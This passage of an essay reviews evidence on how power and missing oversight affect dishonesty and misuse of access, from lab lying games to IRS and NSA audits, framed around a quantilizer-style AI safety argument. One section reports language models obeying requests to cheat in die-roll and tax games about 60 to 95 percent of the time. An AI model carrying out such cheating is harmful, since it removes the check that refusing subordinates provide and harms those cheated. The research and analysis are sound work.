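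*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) examined behaviour such as donating, helping and cooperating. It pooled 106 comparisons between people made to feel more powerful and people made to feel less so. The average difference between the groups (Hedges' g) was −0.08 standard deviations, both for behaviour that researchers observed and for behaviour that participants reported. Neither average is distinguishable from zero.

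Power made participants more generous when other people could see what they did (g = 0.75). When nobody could, it seemed to make them less generous (g = −0.37), although the confidence interval runs from −0.76 to 0.02. Power also increased generosity when an appeal stressed benefits to the giver (g = 0.72) but not when it stressed benefits to others (g = −0.07). Powerful people may thus be generous partly for the sake of their reputation, a motive that a demonstrator whom nobody can see would lack.

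The evidence for this is fragile. The ten comparisons in which others could see the act come from only four works. Two of those works list experiments with the same numbers of participants and the same percentages of women, so Zhu and colleagues may have counted the same experiments twice. More than a dozen effects in their table also fall outside their own confidence intervals, which suggests sign errors. Keeping money instead of donating it is also very different from doing serious harm.

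### Who behaves worse, and when

DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, studied moral identity, which is how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. According to Bendahan and colleagues' summary, people with a weak moral identity were more likely to act in their own interest when they had power. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh found a similar difference between communal and exchange-oriented people. When the researchers asked them to divide work with an absent person, according to MacLellan, communal people took more of it themselves and exchange-oriented people left more for the other person.

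Both results support the view that power lets people act on traits they already have. The honesty result in Bendahan and colleagues' experiment fits that view less well, possibly because a trait that protects people from a small temptation may not protect them from a larger one. Participants who divided up work could save themselves some effort, while Bendahan and colleagues' leaders could repeatedly take money from strangers.

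Culture may even reverse the effect. Cai, Guinote and Kou (2023) ran four studies with 447 people, including one on taking bribes and one on abusing discretion. People with power were more corrupt than those without it if they had an individualist outlook, but less corrupt if they had a collectivist one. A comparison of samples from the UK and China showed the same pattern.

The larger syntheses don't clearly support this. Zhu and colleagues found an average effect on prosocial behaviour of −0.13 in Eastern samples and 0.02 in Western ones. This difference points the other way, but it could easily be chance. Wei and Jiao found that feeling powerful was more strongly linked to reward-seeking behaviour in countries where people accept unequal power more readily, and they class China as one of these. The findings could all be correct, because accepting hierarchy is not the same as being collectivist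 and reward-seeking includes harmless acts. But a designer could not safely assume that demonstrators from a collectivist culture would resist the effects of power.

Having little power can also lead people to behave badly. Dubois, Rucker and Galinsky (2015), whose work is part of Wei and Jiao's meta-analysis, found that power made people more willing to act unethically for their own benefit, while people with less power were more willing to do so for someone else's. Counting lies without recording whom they benefit would miss this difference, for example between a powerless person who lies to protect a friend and a powerful person who lies to get rich. Kim and Guinote (2022) argue that cheating depends on how a situation is framed as well as on power.

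Kim, Shin and Lee (2017) found that powerful people were unethical when their power was secure, but not when they might lose it. This is discouraging, because nobody could easily take power away from a demonstrator with an AI system's reach and no checks. On the other hand, *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* attributes aggression and exploitation to power over other people rather than control over one's own life. A demonstrator who could change any record but gave orders to nobody might therefore be less dangerous than a boss.

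Low status could cancel out that advantage. Fast, Halevy and Galinsky concluded that having some authority but little respect can be "a toxic combination" (Medical Xpress, 2011). They reasoned that people dislike having low status, and that power frees them to act on that feeling. System administrators with broad access and little recognition fit this description rather well.

### The mock prisons

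The Stanford prison experiment is the most famous experiment on power and one of the least reliable. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned healthy students to be guards or prisoners in a makeshift prison in a university basement. The guards made prisoners do push-ups, refused them the toilet and forced them to sleep on concrete. Zimbardo stopped the experiment after six days instead of the planned 14. For decades textbooks presented it as proof that ordinary people become cruel when they have power over others.

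Thibault Le Texier (2019), in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, went through the archives and interviewed 15 participants. He found that the experimenters had given the guards precise instructions about how to treat the prisoners, and had not told the guards that they were subjects too. Data collection was incomplete and biased, and participants almost never forgot that the prison wasn't real. The guards mistreated prisoners, but some of them may have thought they were helping the researchers. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what people do with power when nobody tells them how to use it.

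Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a different mock prison with the BBC, which broadcast it in 2002. They divided 15 men into guards and prisoners but didn't tell the guards how to behave. The guards were uncomfortable with their authority and reluctant to use it, and the prisoners overthrew them. Guards and prisoners then set up a commune. When the commune began to fail, some of the men planned a harsher regime, and the researchers ended the study early. They published their analysis in 2006 as *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny*.

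Being put in charge was clearly not enough to make these guards tyrants. But they knew they were being filmed for television and that millions of people might watch, which is a strong check on anyone's behaviour. The men who planned the harsher regime had also chosen to seek power, so self-selection may have mattered more than the roles they were first given. We can't learn from either prison how often a person with unwatched power becomes cruel.

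### Asking people to remember having power

Many experiments on power never give anyone power. In the recall task, which researchers usually trace to *From power to action* (Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, 2003), participants write about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them. The task is inexpensive, and researchers can randomly assign participants to either version. But as Bendahan and colleagues point out, remembering power isn't the same as having it, and participants may guess what the researchers hope to see.

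Repeat experiments have also produced much smaller effects. A 2012 paper reported that making people feel powerful improved their golf putting and dart throwing by an average of 0.71 standard deviations. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* found an average effect of 0.09 across four new experiments, which is indistinguishable from zero. These experiments did not measure corruption, but their results suggest that the task used to make people feel powerful may be a poor way to do so.

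*When those who know do share* tested whether powerful people keep useful information to themselves. The correlation measuring this "corruptive effect" fell from 0.24 in the first experiment to 0.14 in the next and 0.09 in the last and largest. The paper concludes that power doesn't undermine information sharing.

Other evidence is more favourable. *Are many sex/gender differences really power differences?* (2024) applies p-curve analysis to experiments that manipulated power. If an effect doesn't exist and researchers publish only significant results, the published p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. If the effect is real, they should cluster near zero. The analysis found evidence of real effects in the experiments as a group, but it doesn't establish how large the effects are or which individual findings are true.

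In Zhu and colleagues' data, the average effect of power on prosocial behaviour was close to zero both in 29 comparisons that assigned people to roles (−0.10) and in 66 that relied on remembered or imagined experience (−0.03). A substantially larger effect in the assigned roles would have suggested that recall tasks also understate what real power does.

*Being the boss* (Foulk) used the method outside the laboratory, comparing 108 managers on days when the researchers had made them feel powerful with the same managers on ordinary days. On the days when the researchers had done this, the managers reported behaving more abusively towards co-workers and felt that others had been ruder to them. Their jobs and the checks on them were presumably the same on both kinds of day, so the result supports the idea that feeling powerful has an effect of its own. But the managers described their own behaviour,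 and feeling powerful may have changed what they noticed or were willing to admit.

### What small stakes and short sessions can show

Bendahan and colleagues chose leaders at random in their experiments, so ambition can't explain why the leaders with more power took more money. The experiments also show that people readily break a rule they endorsed minutes earlier when following it costs them money and nobody can punish them.

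The worst thing any of these leaders could do was take about $10 from other students. Many people who would do that would never empty a stranger's bank account, and larger gains might also tempt people who didn't care about $8. The researchers themselves offered the antisocial option, so choosing it may have felt like a legitimate move in a game. They also recorded every decision, even if they couldn't attach a name to it, so a leader who worried about what they thought would have behaved better than one nobody was studying.

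The participants were unusual too, because Kipnis, Bendahan and colleagues, and Giurge and colleagues all used business students. MacLellan cites a 1991 experiment by Cadsby and Maynes in which business and economics students were considerably less likely than nurses to contribute to a shared fund. Nurses might have taken less money from their followers, although power could still have increased the amount.

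We also can't assume that rare harms would double, as the rate did from 39 to 78 percent. A rate of 39 percent can't triple without exceeding 100 percent, but a rate of 1 in 100,000 could rise a thousandfold. A larger laboratory study couldn't measure such a low rate directly. Even if everyone in the 2025 meta-analysis had been able to do something terrible and none had, a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 would still be plausible.

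Small average effects may still matter a lot for rare harms. A correlation of 0.19 corresponds to a difference of about 0.39 standard deviations between two equally large groups. Suppose that people's tendency to do harm follows a bell curve, and that only 1 person in 100,000 has a strong enough tendency to do something terrible. If power raised everyone's tendency by 0.39 standard deviations, about 1 person in 19,000 would reach that level, a fivefold increase. But nobody knows whether the bell curve holds at such extremes, or whether power that leads students to keep an extra $3 in an experiment also makes people more likely to commit atrocities.

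## Experiments that remove observation and punishment

Researchers can also keep people's position the same and lower only the chance that they will be caught or punished. Of the four accounts of power, only the one that attributes bad behavior to impunity predicts that people will then behave worse.

### Dice that nobody else can see

In an experiment introduced by the economists Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, a participant rolls a die in private and tells the researcher the number. Higher numbers earn more money, and nobody can catch a participant who rolls a 1 and reports a 6.

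The lying still shows up in the reports of a large group. Out of 600 honest people, about 100 should report a 1. If only 48 do, then about 52 of the 100 who rolled a 1 claimed something better. Researchers also measure how much a group gained by lying:

Standardised report = (average payment − honest average) / (highest payment − honest average).

If each point on the die pays $1, honest people earn $3.50 on average and the most anyone can earn is $6. A group that averages $4.25 earns $0.75 of the possible $2.50 above the honest average, so its score is 0.3. A score of 0 means the group took no more than honest people would, and a score of 1 means everyone claimed a 6.

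*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled 90 studies with 44,390 people in 47 countries. On average, people took only 23.4% of what they could have gained by lying. Higher stakes hardly changed this share. The most a person could gain ranged from a few cents to $50, and each extra dollar raised or lowered the share by at most half a percentage point. People who made many reports in a row didn't claim more over time. In experiments with repeated coin flips, fewer than 1 person in 20 always claimed the winning side.

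Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019), in *The Truth About Lies*, combined 565 experiments and estimated how many people lie. In coin-flip games, about 30 percent of people with a losing result claimed to have won. Half of the players in a fair coin flip win honestly, so about 15 percent of all players lied. The estimate for die-roll games was 52 percent, but it is based on people who rolled the lowest number and had the most to gain by lying, so the true share is probably lower. In games where players could mislead another player for money, 51 percent did.

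These averages are rough. *Meaningless Means #3* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023), a post on the blog Data Colada, describes a group of 60 people of whom only about four should have seen the lowest result. None of the 60 reported it, so the meta-analysis recorded that everyone had lied. The meta-analysis also counted one paper about lying to win a chocolate as 48 separate experiments. Counting it once would raise the coin-flip figure from 30 to 35 percent. In response, Gerlach and colleagues corrected some errors and arrived at 30 percent for coin flips and 50 percent for dice. They had already found signs of publication bias, and journals have since retracted several papers on dishonesty amid allegations of data fraud.

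Abeler and colleagues ran further experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why so many pass up money they could get by lying. In one, participants drew from an urn and reported whether they had won. When the researchers raised the chance of winning from 10 to 60 percent, the share of losers who claimed to have won rose by almost 30 percentage points, presumably because the claim had become more believable. In another, people lied less when a computer recorded the true result, even though the researchers had tried to reassure them that lying would have no consequences. Leading participants to expect more lying from others made no clear difference. Only two of the explanations the researchers considered fitted all the results, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest.

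A private die roll doesn't remove every check, because the researcher still hears the report and may doubt it. This restrains people who care what the researcher thinks. Only the wish to be honest would restrain someone who could act without reporting to anyone.

### Wallets handed to strangers

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) tested people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Research assistants took 17,303 wallets to banks, hotels, post offices, museums and public offices in 40 countries. Each assistant claimed to have found the wallet in the street, asked an employee at the counter to take care of it, and left without giving contact details. The wallets were transparent and held a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45.

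Employees contacted the owners of 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also put $94.15 in some wallets. Employees in those countries reported 46 percent of the wallets with no money, 61 percent of those with the smaller sum and 72 percent of those with the larger one. Only 29 percent of academic economists and 18 percent of members of the public predicted that the American rate would rise with the sum. On average, the economists expected it to fall slightly, and the public expected it to fall from 73 to 55 percent.

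Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain the result. The effect of money was much the same whether or not security cameras or other people were present, and in the United States it didn't depend on how strict a state's lost-property law was.

The economic model of crime can explain the result only if guilt about keeping a wallet grows faster than the gain as the amount of money inside increases. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Concern for the owner also mattered. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, which is useless to anyone but the owner.

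By contrast, the student leaders who set their own pay took more from their followers when they could gain more. But the experimenters had offered them the selfish options, and choosing an option that someone has offered may not feel like theft. People with broad system access may not feel that they are stealing either if the system allows what they do.

Not every unreported wallet was stolen. In the three countries with the extra condition, more than half of the wallets without money went unreported, although there was almost nothing in them to steal. Many employees must have been busy or forgetful. Twenty-eight percent of the wallets with $94.15 went unreported, but the share of employees who kept the money was probably lower. Average reporting rates ranged from 14 percent in one country to 76 percent in another, so a result from one place may not hold elsewhere. The employees were also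 at work, and the person who handed them the wallet could have come back to ask about it.

### Leaving the lie to a machine

People may cheat more if they never have to state what they want. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid 597 Americans 1 cent per point for ten die rolls. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to report for them.

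| How the participant reported | What the participant had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Report each roll | 95% |
| Through rules | State which number the program should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Through examples | Choose one of three sets of training data, which were honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes | About 50% |
| Through a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

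In a second experiment with 801 people, those in the three groups with a program could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. About half used the program, and their rates of honesty were almost the same as in the first experiment.

The figure for the dial needs some caution because only one of the seven settings counted as honest. If everyone had chosen at random, about 14 percent of people would have looked honest. However, the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers people reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. The 95 percent figure is also unusually high for a die-roll game. The rolls appeared on a computer screen, which tends to make people more honest, and nobody could gain more than 25 cents by lying.

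In other experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. About a quarter asked for some cheating in the die-roll game, and they asked machines for it no more often than they asked people. In a similar game about paying tax, participants asked machines for slightly more cheating than they asked people for.

Human agents obeyed only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Language models obeyed about 60 percent in the tax game and 95 percent in the die-roll game. These were older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they obeyed less often when the researchers added an explicit ban on cheating. The human refusals show that subordinates can act as a check on the person giving orders, a check that is missing when someone works through obedient software.

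Delegation sometimes makes people less selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a group game. The paper also cites an experiment in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person, and another in which people who could choose someone to make donations for them tended to choose whoever would donate least.

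A person in an AI system's position would probably set many goals and carry out few of the steps personally. Records of that person doing their own work could therefore overstate how honest they would be in that position.

### Call centres and village roads

In *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) studied callers at a telemarketing company while how often the company monitored them varied. The callers otherwise did their normal work under their normal managers. A significant fraction cheated more when monitoring fell, roughly as the economic model predicts, but a substantial proportion didn't respond to the change.

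The difference was related to how well callers felt the company treated them. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, 156 callers answered a survey that included statements such as "The company cares about me". Those whose attitudes toward the company were below the median logged 79 percent more "bad calls", the study's sign of cheating. Resentment may have led them to cheat, or they may have excused their cheating by thinking badly of the company. Either way, loyalty to a good employer might not protect strangers whose records an employee can open.

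Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, measured missing money in Indonesian village road projects. The sample was 608 villages in East and Central Java, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by the poverty research network J-PAL. Engineers independently estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken compared their estimates with the spending the villages reported. The government normally audited 4 percent of projects. Announcing that it would audit every project reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points.

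Encouraging more villagers to help with monitoring had little effect on average. According to the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, this encouragement reduced missing wages but not missing materials. That may be because villagers knew whether they had been paid but couldn't easily tell how much gravel was in a road. A supervisor who can't understand what a powerful person is doing may be equally ineffective.

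Olken's figures are amounts of money, so they don't show what share of officials stole. He also compared a weak check with a strong one, since even a 4 percent chance of an audit may have deterred some people.

### Diplomats who didn't have to pay for parking

Until late 2002, New York City could not make United Nations diplomats pay their parking fines. The police still wrote tickets, and the city recorded whose car each ticket was for, so diplomats could be caught but not punished. *Cultures of Corruption* (Fisman and Miguel, 2006) reports that diplomats ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million, between November 1997 and the end of 2002. Most violations were minor, but 7 percent were for blocking a fire hydrant.

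Missions from the Scandinavian countries and Canada had no unpaid parking violations, although the simple economic model predicts that diplomats from every country would park illegally once it cost them nothing. Kuwait, Egypt, Chad and Sudan had some of the highest rates per diplomat. Diplomats from countries that score badly on corruption surveys generally had more unpaid tickets, even after Fisman and Miguel allowed for national income.

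Jensenius and Wood (2016), in *Caught in the Act but Not Punished*, studied how many diplomats took advantage of their immunity. They sorted 1,994 diplomats into four groups according to how far the law constrains powerful people in their home countries.

| Home country | Never left a ticket unpaid | Averaged more than one unpaid ticket a month |
|---|---|---|
| Strong rule of law (such as Germany and Japan) | 92% | 1% |
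| Somewhat weaker limits on elites (such as Argentina and South Korea) | 77% | 6% |
| Uncertain rule of law (such as Colombia and India) | 80% | 9% |
| Elites mostly above the law (such as Kenya and Kuwait) | 61% | 17% |

Across all four groups, about 78 percent of diplomats never left a ticket unpaid. This probably overstates their restraint, partly because some may not have had a car. The data also include only 17,972 violations, while Fisman and Miguel report 150,000 unpaid tickets. Some of the missing tickets belonged to cars registered to a whole mission, and others may have belonged to people whose names the researchers couldn't match or whose countries were not in the four groups. If many belonged to diplomats counted as having none, more than 22 percent exploited their immunity.

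Restraint also weakened with time. Fisman and Miguel found that unpaid violations rose by 8 to 18 percent each time a diplomat's stay in New York doubled in length, and that the increase was larger for diplomats from more corrupt countries. Jensenius and Wood call this weakening "constraint decay". Few diplomats in any group had unpaid tickets in their first three months. Unpaid tickets rose soon afterwards among diplomats from the two groups with the weakest rule of law, and later among those from the other two. Die-roll experiments may miss this kind of change because participants who report fifty rolls in one sitting don't have a year, as diplomats did, to learn that violations go unpunished.

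In October 2002 a new law let New York City tow diplomats' cars, revoke their parking permits and recover 110 percent of the unpaid fines from American aid to their countries. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, report that unpaid violations then fell sharply. Differences between countries shrank but did not disappear.

Unpaid violations had also fallen by about 80 percent for a time after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although the city still had no power to punish diplomats. They fell especially sharply among diplomats from countries with large Muslim populations. Fisman and Miguel suggest that diplomats may have feared police harassment or bad publicity. Immunity from fines therefore did not remove every check on their behavior. The well-behaved diplomats may also have worried about their reputations at home, though Fisman and Miguel found little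 European press coverage of individual offenders and no sign that governments recalled them early.

### A warning email in a hospital

The hospital trial most closely resembles the situation of someone with broad access to a computer system. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 medical staff at a large academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, the centre's monitoring system had caught each of them opening the record of a patient they were not treating, without permission.

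That same night, 219 of them received an email. It said that the hospital had identified them as opening a patient's record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 received no email. The hospital disciplined nobody in either group until the trial was over.

By the end of July, 4 of the 219 people who received a warning (2 percent) had committed another violation, compared with 90 of the 225 who received no warning (40 percent). Those 90 people committed 326 further violations, 313 of which involved the same patient as the first time. Most of them apparently kept going back to a record that interested them, such as a relative's or colleague's, rather than browsing more widely.

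The email told staff that the hospital could see what they were doing, which also implied that they might be punished. This was apparently enough to stop almost all repeat violations by these staff, even though the email itself did not remove anyone's access or impose any punishment.

The size of the effect is less certain than the headline figures suggest. The rate of repeat offending was about 22 times higher without a warning, but only four people in the warned group reoffended, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 59. The article describes the trial as nonrandomized but also says that the hospital "randomly selected" who got the email. If someone chose the recipients in another way, the two groups may have differed from the start. The methods section also contains an unrelated sentence about comparing Medicaid costs at nonprofit and for-profit hospitals. One of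 the three authors, Nick Culbertson, worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records and benefits from evidence that monitoring works.

Everyone in the trial had also broken the rule before. Most of their colleagues may never have wanted to open a record improperly, in which case a warning would not change their behavior. The trial therefore doesn't show that hospital staff in general would snoop 22 times as often if monitoring stopped.

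### How many people exploit a missing check

A reasonable estimate for minor wrongs is that between a fifth and a half of tempted people will exploit a missing check at least once. The low end comes from the diplomats and the high end from people who rolled the lowest number on a die. This range is a judgement, because the studies measured different acts over very different periods. It also averages over places where people behave very differently. For example, only 8 percent of diplomats from countries with a strong rule of law left a ticket unpaid.

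Far fewer people take everything they can. Fewer than 1 in 20 coin-flippers always claimed to have won, and only about 1 diplomat in 70 averaged more than five unpaid tickets a month. But a small number of people can do much of the harm. In the hospital, the 90 repeat offenders were two-fifths of the staff who received no warning but committed three-quarters of that group's violations. An AI system trained on everything a group of people did would learn from each violation, so the worst offenders would influence it out of proportion to their number.

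Norms restrain most of the others, and the wallet results suggest that conscience can become stronger as the wrong becomes more serious. The share of people who would do something terrible without checks should therefore be much smaller than a fifth. These experiments can't show how much smaller, because the worst acts they measured were petty theft, snooping and stealing from a road budget.

Norms would have to be extremely strong to produce the low harm rates that make a quantilizer safe. Suppose norms completely restrain some people, and 1 in every 100 plans from everyone else is seriously harmful. Norms would then have to restrain 999 people in 1,000 to keep the overall rate at 1 in 100,000. If they restrained only 980, the rate would be 1 in 5,000.

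## Audits of people who can look up private records

Tax officials, police officers and intelligence analysts can often look up private records about people they know. Their employers log what they do, and they can lose their jobs for misuse, so their rates of misuse are a baseline for ordinary human behavior and don't measure the effects of unchecked power. But unlike laboratory participants, they have real privileged access, often for years. A count of misuse cases means little unless we also know how many people had access and how the cases were discovered.

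### The tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, forbids employees to open, or try to open, tax records that their work doesn't require. Deliberately opening such records has been a specific crime since 1997.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, or TIGTA, investigates suspected violations. According to TIGTA's *Access to and Safeguarding Federal Tax Information, Investigating Unauthorized Access* (2024), 91,661 people had authorisation to use at least one sensitive IRS system on 13 July 2023, including 5,068 contractors. TIGTA investigated 1,028 cases of unauthorised access or disclosure between the start of fiscal 2018, in October 2017, and that date. This is a period of about 5.8 years, so the rate is:

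91,661 users × 5.8 years ≈ 530,000 user-years

1,028 cases ÷ 530,000 user-years ≈ 1.9 investigated cases per 1,000 user-years.

Many investigations don't end in a finding of guilt. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and GAO's *IRS Security of Taxpayer Information* (2022) covers 1,694 cases that the IRS closed between fiscal 2012 and 2021. The IRS decided that the employee had broken the rule in 462 of them, or 27 percent. It found no proof in 852 and closed the other 380 without a decision because the employee had left. Applying the 27 percent to the more recent cases gives:

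1.9 × 0.27 ≈ 0.5 substantiated cases per 1,000 user-years.

That is about one for every 2,000 people with access for a year. Both rates are approximate. The user count comes from a single day but is applied to almost six years, and it includes contractors. The 27 percent covers only employees and comes from an earlier, overlapping period. However, dividing the 462 violations in GAO's own cases over ten years by the 86,593 employees listed as having access in 2023 also gives about 0.5 per 1,000 user-years.

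The true rate could be higher even among the cases investigators knew about. If everyone who left before a decision had broken the rule, the rate would be nearly 1 per 1,000 user-years. TIGTA's investigators also seem to need less evidence to conclude that someone broke the rule than the IRS managers who make the final decision. They refer a case to prosecutors when they find enough evidence to suggest a violation, and they referred 648 of the 1,028 cases (63 percent). If all of those were violations, the rate would be about 1.2 per 1,000 user-years. Prosecutors declined 642 of the referrals and had accepted or were still considering the other six.

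Cases begin when colleagues report someone, outsiders complain, or a dedicated group at TIGTA finds suspicious behaviour in access logs. But GAO found that the IRS had left seven tax processing systems off its inventory of systems that store taxpayer information, which limited the agency's efforts to prevent unauthorised access.

Employees seem more likely to misuse records when they have more opportunity. The division that processes individual tax returns had 42 percent of the IRS workforce between 2015 and 2021 but 58 percent of the investigations, so its employees were nearly twice as likely as others to be under investigation. IRS officials said this was because more of the division's employees use tax records in their normal work. Authority over other people seems to matter less, since managers committed less than 10 percent of the violations and made up about 9 percent of the staff,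 although they may have had less reason to open tax records.

Employees with less than six years' service made up 22 percent of the workforce and committed about 16 percent of the violations. Those with 21 or more years' service also committed less than their share, so violations did not simply increase with length of service. The lower rate among newer employees loosely resembles the pattern among the New York diplomats, who behaved well at first and worse later.

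Most of the known violations involved looking at records without passing them on. GAO reports that the IRS substantiated 49 cases in which an employee had disclosed tax information, or about one for every 18,000 user-years, again using the 2023 number of employees. The real rate is probably higher, because GAO could not tell whether another thousand or so disclosure investigations involved tax information. The number of cases also doesn't show how much damage each one did. In fiscal 2021, the IRS notified 51 taxpayers because of 11 violations, whereas a single contractor leaked thousands of tax returns to news organisations.

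Newer figures show no sign of a fall up to 2023. The Washington Times (2024) reports 115 cases of unauthorised access in 2020, 121 in 2021, 123 in 2022 and 125 by July 2023. If the 2023 count covers the fiscal year from October, the full-year pace was about 160. More recent rates are harder to calculate. The IRS workforce fell from about 103,000 to 77,000 between January and May 2025 (TIGTA, 2025), so the 2023 user count is out of date. TIGTA accepted 1,577 allegations against IRS employees in the six months to March 2026, but this total covers all misconduct, not just unauthorised access.

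### The National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government. In September 2013, its inspector general answered a senator's question about employees' deliberate misuse of this power by listing 12 substantiated cases since the start of 2003 (NSA Office of the Inspector General, 2013). Two other investigations were still open, and the office was considering a third.

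At least seven of the 12 people had targeted a current or former partner. One woman found an unfamiliar foreign number in her husband's phone and used the NSA's system to collect calls on it, which recorded her husband's voice. Another employee monitored his girlfriend's phone for about a month to find out whether she was involved with local officials. In a case unrelated to romance, a member of the military searched a country's telephone numbers to help him learn its language.

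The way these cases came to light is more worrying than their number:

| How the misuse came to light | Cases |
|---|---|
| A polygraph test or the person's own admission | 5 |
| A review of search logs | 4 |
| A tip from another government employee | 1 |
| Method not stated | 2 |

At least half of the known cases came to light without a log review. One man admitted in 2011, shortly before a polygraph test, that he had looked up his girlfriend's phone number "out of curiosity" in 2004. If he had left the agency a year earlier, the search might never have been discovered. In another case, the tip came from a colleague of a woman who suspected that the employee she was sleeping with was listening to her calls. Investigators found that he had targeted nine women's phone numbers over about five years.

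When the log reviews caught misuse, they caught it quickly. In 2005 a member of the military got access to the interception system and, on his first day, searched for six email addresses belonging to an American ex-girlfriend. A review found the searches four days later. He testified that he had wanted to practise on the system and that the searches had returned nothing. The military demoted him, halved his pay for two months, restricted his movements for 45 days and gave him 45 days of extra duty. Because he made the searches on his first day, his case fits better with the idea that access lets people act on wishes they already have than with the idea that power corrupts them over time. A single case can't settle the matter, though, and some people may feel powerful as soon as they log in.

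Log reviews uncovered four cases, all involving searches of communications. Another four people had ordered the system to start collecting from a phone, which is more intrusive, and they were discovered through a polygraph test, two admissions and the tip. With so few cases, this difference could be chance, but reviewers may also have checked searches more closely.

Twelve cases in 10.7 years is about one a year. The letter doesn't give the number of people who could use the system, so we can't calculate a harm rate from it. Assuming 10,000 users throughout, the recorded rate would be about 0.1 cases per 1,000 user-years. With 1,000 users, it would be ten times higher. Both rates would leave out anyone who neither confessed nor was caught by a log review.

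Punishment was also uncertain, because seven of the 12 people resigned or retired before the agency could discipline them. Some of them still lost their careers, but leaving was a much smaller loss for anyone already planning to retire.

### Police searches in Minnesota

In Minnesota, police can look up drivers' addresses, photographs and other details in a state database. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Law Enforcement’s Use of State Databases* (2013) found that more than 11,000 law enforcement personnel made about 3.8 million searches through the database's website in fiscal 2012. State records showed that 88 of them misused the database that year, or about 8 per 1,000 users.

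The auditors then looked for suspicious patterns in the search logs. They counted a user's searches as questionable if the user had looked up people with the same name or surname, or had searched disproportionately for one sex. More than half of the users, at least 5,500 people, met at least one of these criteria. That is more than 60 times as many as the 88 in the records.

According to the Minnesota Legislative Audit Commission's *Minutes* (2013), auditors told legislators it was undetermined whether law enforcement users' questionable searches of driver data were misuse or part of their work. Some reporters still treated misuse as proven. The full headline of Techdirt's *State Audit Finds More Than Half Of Minnesota's 11,000 Law Enforcement Users* (2013) adds that these users "Misused Driver Data".

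The criteria would catch many innocent people. The average user made about 345 searches a year. If 1 percent of drivers are named Johnson, an officer named Johnson who made that many searches would look up three or four Johnsons on average, even without ever looking up a relative. An officer who investigated domestic violence or worked near a men's prison could easily search for one sex much more than the other.

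The patterns are still some evidence of misuse, because family members and attractive strangers are obvious targets for a curious officer. CBS News (2013) reported on a Minnesota natural-resources officer who had looked up thousands of people, most of them women. The state fired him and prosecutors brought misdemeanour charges. The criteria would also miss an officer who looked up a male neighbour with a different surname, or who looked up equal numbers of men and women for bad reasons. The figure of more than half is therefore neither an estimate of how many users misused the database nor a strict upper limit.

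The count of 88 has the opposite problem, because it includes only cases that someone asked about. Austin Daily Herald's *No Austin, Mower law enforcement accused of abusing license data* (2013) reports, quoting the full audit, that these cases came from state inquiries that law enforcement agencies then investigated. The state's own divisions did little monitoring of the logs. A state official told legislators that her department could identify a search but left the officer's employer to decide whether it was misuse. Employers are well placed to judge because they know which cases an officer is working on, but they may also prefer not to find misuse.

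If one in ten of the users with questionable searches had misused the database, that would be about 550 people, or 50 per 1,000 user-years, and the state would have recorded roughly one in six of them. The auditors' findings are also compatible with much lower and much higher rates.

The auditors also counted work-related searches as misuse if the law didn't allow them, and said that a search could be inappropriate without being malicious or for personal gain. In a separate police database, for example, some staff had run checks for gun permits, which was part of their work but not a use the law permitted. The 88 may therefore include people who misunderstood the rules as well as people who spied on their exes.

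Minnesota later tightened its checks. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor reported in April 2014 that police now had to state a purpose when they looked at drivers' photographs, and that the state had begun random audits and introduced a tool for finding unusual patterns. The Austin Daily Herald's *Minn. audit finds half of cops did questionable searches* (2016) reports that the state disclosed only a handful of cases in which police employees were disciplined for database misuse between 2013 and 2015. The low number could mean either that better checks deterred misuse or that employers punished few of the people who still did it.

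### FBI searches of intercepted communications

Under a law known as Section 702, the US government collects communications by targeting foreigners abroad. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search some of these communications, which can include Americans' messages. An FBI employee who wants to search for an American must therefore have specific facts suggesting that the search will find foreign intelligence, and must normally get approval first.

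The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) covers the year from April 2024, when Congress tightened the rules. Lawyers at the Department of Justice (DOJ) checked all 9,089 searches that FBI employees had labelled as being about Americans. They found that 127, or 1.4 percent, broke a rule. Most of these were plainly mistakes or failures of paperwork:

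| What went wrong | Searches |
|---|---|
| A typing error in the search term | 37 |
| A search that was broader than it should have been | 13 |
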